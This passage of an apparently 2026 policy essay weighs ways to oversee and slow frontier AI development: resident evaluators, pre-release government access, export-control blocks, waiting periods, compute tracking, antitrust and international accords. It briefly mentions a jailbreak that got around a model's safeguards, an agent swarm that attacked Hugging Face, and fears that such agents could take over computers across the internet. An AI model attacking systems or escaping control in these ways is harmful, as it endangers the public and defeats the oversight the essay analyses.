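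Putting outsiders inside the company is a quicker way to get information. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that each leading developer give independent evaluators roughly the access its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and would examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic has committed to this without waiting for a law and has started working with such evaluators.

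The White House then took up a similar idea. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Under such an arrangement, an evaluator who finds something alarming can tell the company and perhaps the public, but can't make anyone stop.

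### Access before release and the power to block

The federal government has relied more on officials' judgement. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" under which companies give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Just Security, a legal website, argues that the order could not lawfully have created one, because it relies on no existing statute that would allow this and Congress has not passed a new one.

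Within days the government blocked two models by another route. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers, to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, calls the measure chaotic. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 for all users until 1 July. Later in June, under government pressure, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, because officials judged its abilities similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic.

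This kind of discretion helps when dangers are hard to predict, because officials can respond to newly discovered ones that a law would have had to describe in advance. The discovery in June was apparently a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, which Amazon had reported.

But the official also has to recognise the danger and respond sensibly. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the 12 June decision as arbitrary, because the government had no formal testing process or agreed threshold and acted only after customers had started to rely on the model. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had hired none of the experts it needed and was now running an "almost vibes-based system" of approval, according to PYMNTS.

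Companies have had trouble finding out what the rules are. According to the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finalised its framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center considers the framework "voluntary" in name only. In October, Conner (2026) could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers. Secrecy may be justified for the details of a test for weapons knowledge, but it is harder to justify for who has to take the test, since developers can't prepare if they don't know whether they have to take it.

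Thirty days is also a short time to find dangers that officials aren't already looking for. METR's evaluators spent 11 weeks at Anthropic on a single question, how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and were still unsure.

A check before release also misses models that companies never release. The more capable of the two models in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal prototype that OpenAI had never meant to sell. If AI speeds up AI research, companies may use the models that matter most internally for months before anyone outside has access to them. The EU's law has a similar gap because it partly exempts models that a developer uses only internally.

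Blocking a model doesn't work once its weights are public. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls have to apply earlier. The order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 would have achieved little if thousands of people had already downloaded the model.

Congress could give the government a clearer power to block AI models. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating. The bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws and would not have required evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic agreed to rewrite the wording on state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise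 its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

Amodei's next proposal, at the end of November, was stronger on all three points. Stanton (2026) describes it in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Government agencies or licensed organisations would have to test leading models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. The government could block a model's release, or even its training and use inside a company, if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. A federal law would set minimum requirements, and states could set stricter ones in most areas (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

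The word "imminent" in the leaked bill would cause the most trouble if AI progress were fast. To prove that a catastrophe is imminent, a government has to know roughly what a model will do and when, and it can't know that about a new kind of ability. A standard of "unacceptable risk" avoids this problem but leaves much more to officials' judgment, so Amodei adds that they should have to follow a defined procedure.

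### Proposals to slow down or stop

The most drastic proposal, the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, has no legal force. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. More than 50,000 people had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety described it in its newsletter, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists in the world.

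Enforcing a ban on superintelligence would require knowing which training run would produce it, though not when it will arrive. Nobody can predict a model's abilities that well, so anyone enforcing the ban would have to stop development well before it became dangerous.

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how the international halt that the institute favours might be enforced. Governments would ban training above a threshold of computing power, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and inspect one another's sites. People could keep using existing models.

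He argues that the rules have to stop a dangerous model before it is trained, because stopping it afterwards is much harder. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest public models fit on an ordinary hard drive, and no country could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Governments therefore have to start tracking chips now if they might want to stop AI later.

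Better training methods would weaken this threshold, like any other. If a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model, monitoring data centres would be useless. Barnett would therefore also restrict research that makes AI more capable in general, perhaps by regularly interviewing researchers. This would severely restrict science, and it would fail if AI systems could do the research themselves. The plan works well when the timing of the danger is uncertain, but much less well when it is unclear which methods will produce it.

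Employees of leading AI companies asked for much less in the letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July. More than 1,200 had signed it within a day or so, including Amodei and Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the ability to pause rather than a pause itself. They addressed the government because a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its competitors, a problem described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

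By September Amodei wanted a slowdown. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time, and studying the weak models of the day to make later ones safe would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He thinks today's models are good enough to learn from, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He considered a slowdown urgent because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over computers across the internet.

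His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turns this into an outline for legislation. Its most specific proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a model with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones could help build the next generation. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself.

The length matters a great deal. Suppose each new model helps to build the next, and that a company makes no progress on the next one during the wait:

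| Days needed to build the next model | Models a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 15.2 | 3.7 |

A 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations a year, however good AI became at research. This limit is useful when rule-makers can't predict the pace of progress. The 14-day wait hardly matters at today's speed, and would still allow up to 26 generations a year.

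The arithmetic exaggerates the effect, because companies could keep working with older models during the wait. They could also avoid the wait by improving their models in small steps, so that no model is "significantly" greater than the last. Ten improvements of 5% compound to 63%. A limit on the number of generations also would not prevent one new method from making a model ten times better at once.

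Amodei seems to recognize this, since he also wants legislation on how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry. Such legislation would require an agreed measure of capability. One candidate is pretraining loss, which Pachocki has proposed limiting, though it would miss improvements from post-training.

Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares still rose about 7% after the announcement, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

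### Objections to a slowdown

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping the rules for its own benefit (Axios' *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, also reports little enthusiasm for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Sacks's charge has some basis, because testing and resident evaluators cost money that Anthropic has and a newcomer may not, and a slower race benefits whoever is ahead. But a company that only wanted protection from competitors would have little reason to invite the government to block its own training runs. Motive matters most where the plan is vague, such as on who decides what counts as a "significantly" better model.

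A joint slowdown may also be illegal. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Agreements between rivals to produce less are suspect under competition law because customers usually end up paying more for a worse product.

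Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman thought safety work could go ahead without one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. A law that imposed the same waiting period on everyone would largely avoid the antitrust problem, since the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. State legislators, who consider the law too slow, have nevertheless asked the companies to negotiate a deal, which would raise that problem.

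The most influential objection in Washington concerns competition with China. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that the American restrictions on new models could slow innovation at home and give Chinese developers a victory abroad. The best Chinese models are some months behind the American ones. A single 90-day wait might leave some of that lead intact, but a wait before every new generation could soon erase it unless China slowed down too.

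Amodei accepts the concern, which is partly why he rejects a full pause. He would hold China back while American companies slow down. To do this, he would block its access to advanced chips, the machines that make them and data centres abroad, and protect American models from theft and imitation. Some of these restrictions already exist. Since 19 November, companies have needed an American licence to use advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

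This policy would work only if chips remain the main constraint. If better methods cut the computing power needed by a factor of anything close to 60 each year, China could catch up with the chips it already has. The policy also gives China little reason to cooperate on safety, although Amodei wants that cooperation too.

Some safety advocates say the industry's proposals are far too weak. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, demanding a ban on AI that builds its own successors. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The critics' strongest argument is that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone, while Anthropic is willing to try only 14 days alone. He could reply that a long wait by one company would only let its competitors overtake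 it, but then the longer wait depends on a law that he can't be sure of getting.

The prospects for such a law are uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority, but Trump can veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes divided government as a chance for light regulation that both sides could accept. Disclosure rules might pass on those terms, but a speed limit probably wouldn't unless another accident changed the president's mind.

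### International agreements

Slowing AI development is easier if rival countries do it together, but no binding agreement requires them to. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

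Shared warnings could still be valuable, because the first sign of an unexpected ability may appear in only one company or country. The promise to test is weaker, because a developer that doesn't want a test can decide that it wouldn't be appropriate.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A year would be very fast for an international agreement but slow compared with AI's progress. A treaty that named particular models or abilities could be out of date before countries ratified it, so the framework would need a body that can revise the rules.

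In his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can't slow AI development, but the two governments can use it without first agreeing on how dangerous AI will become.
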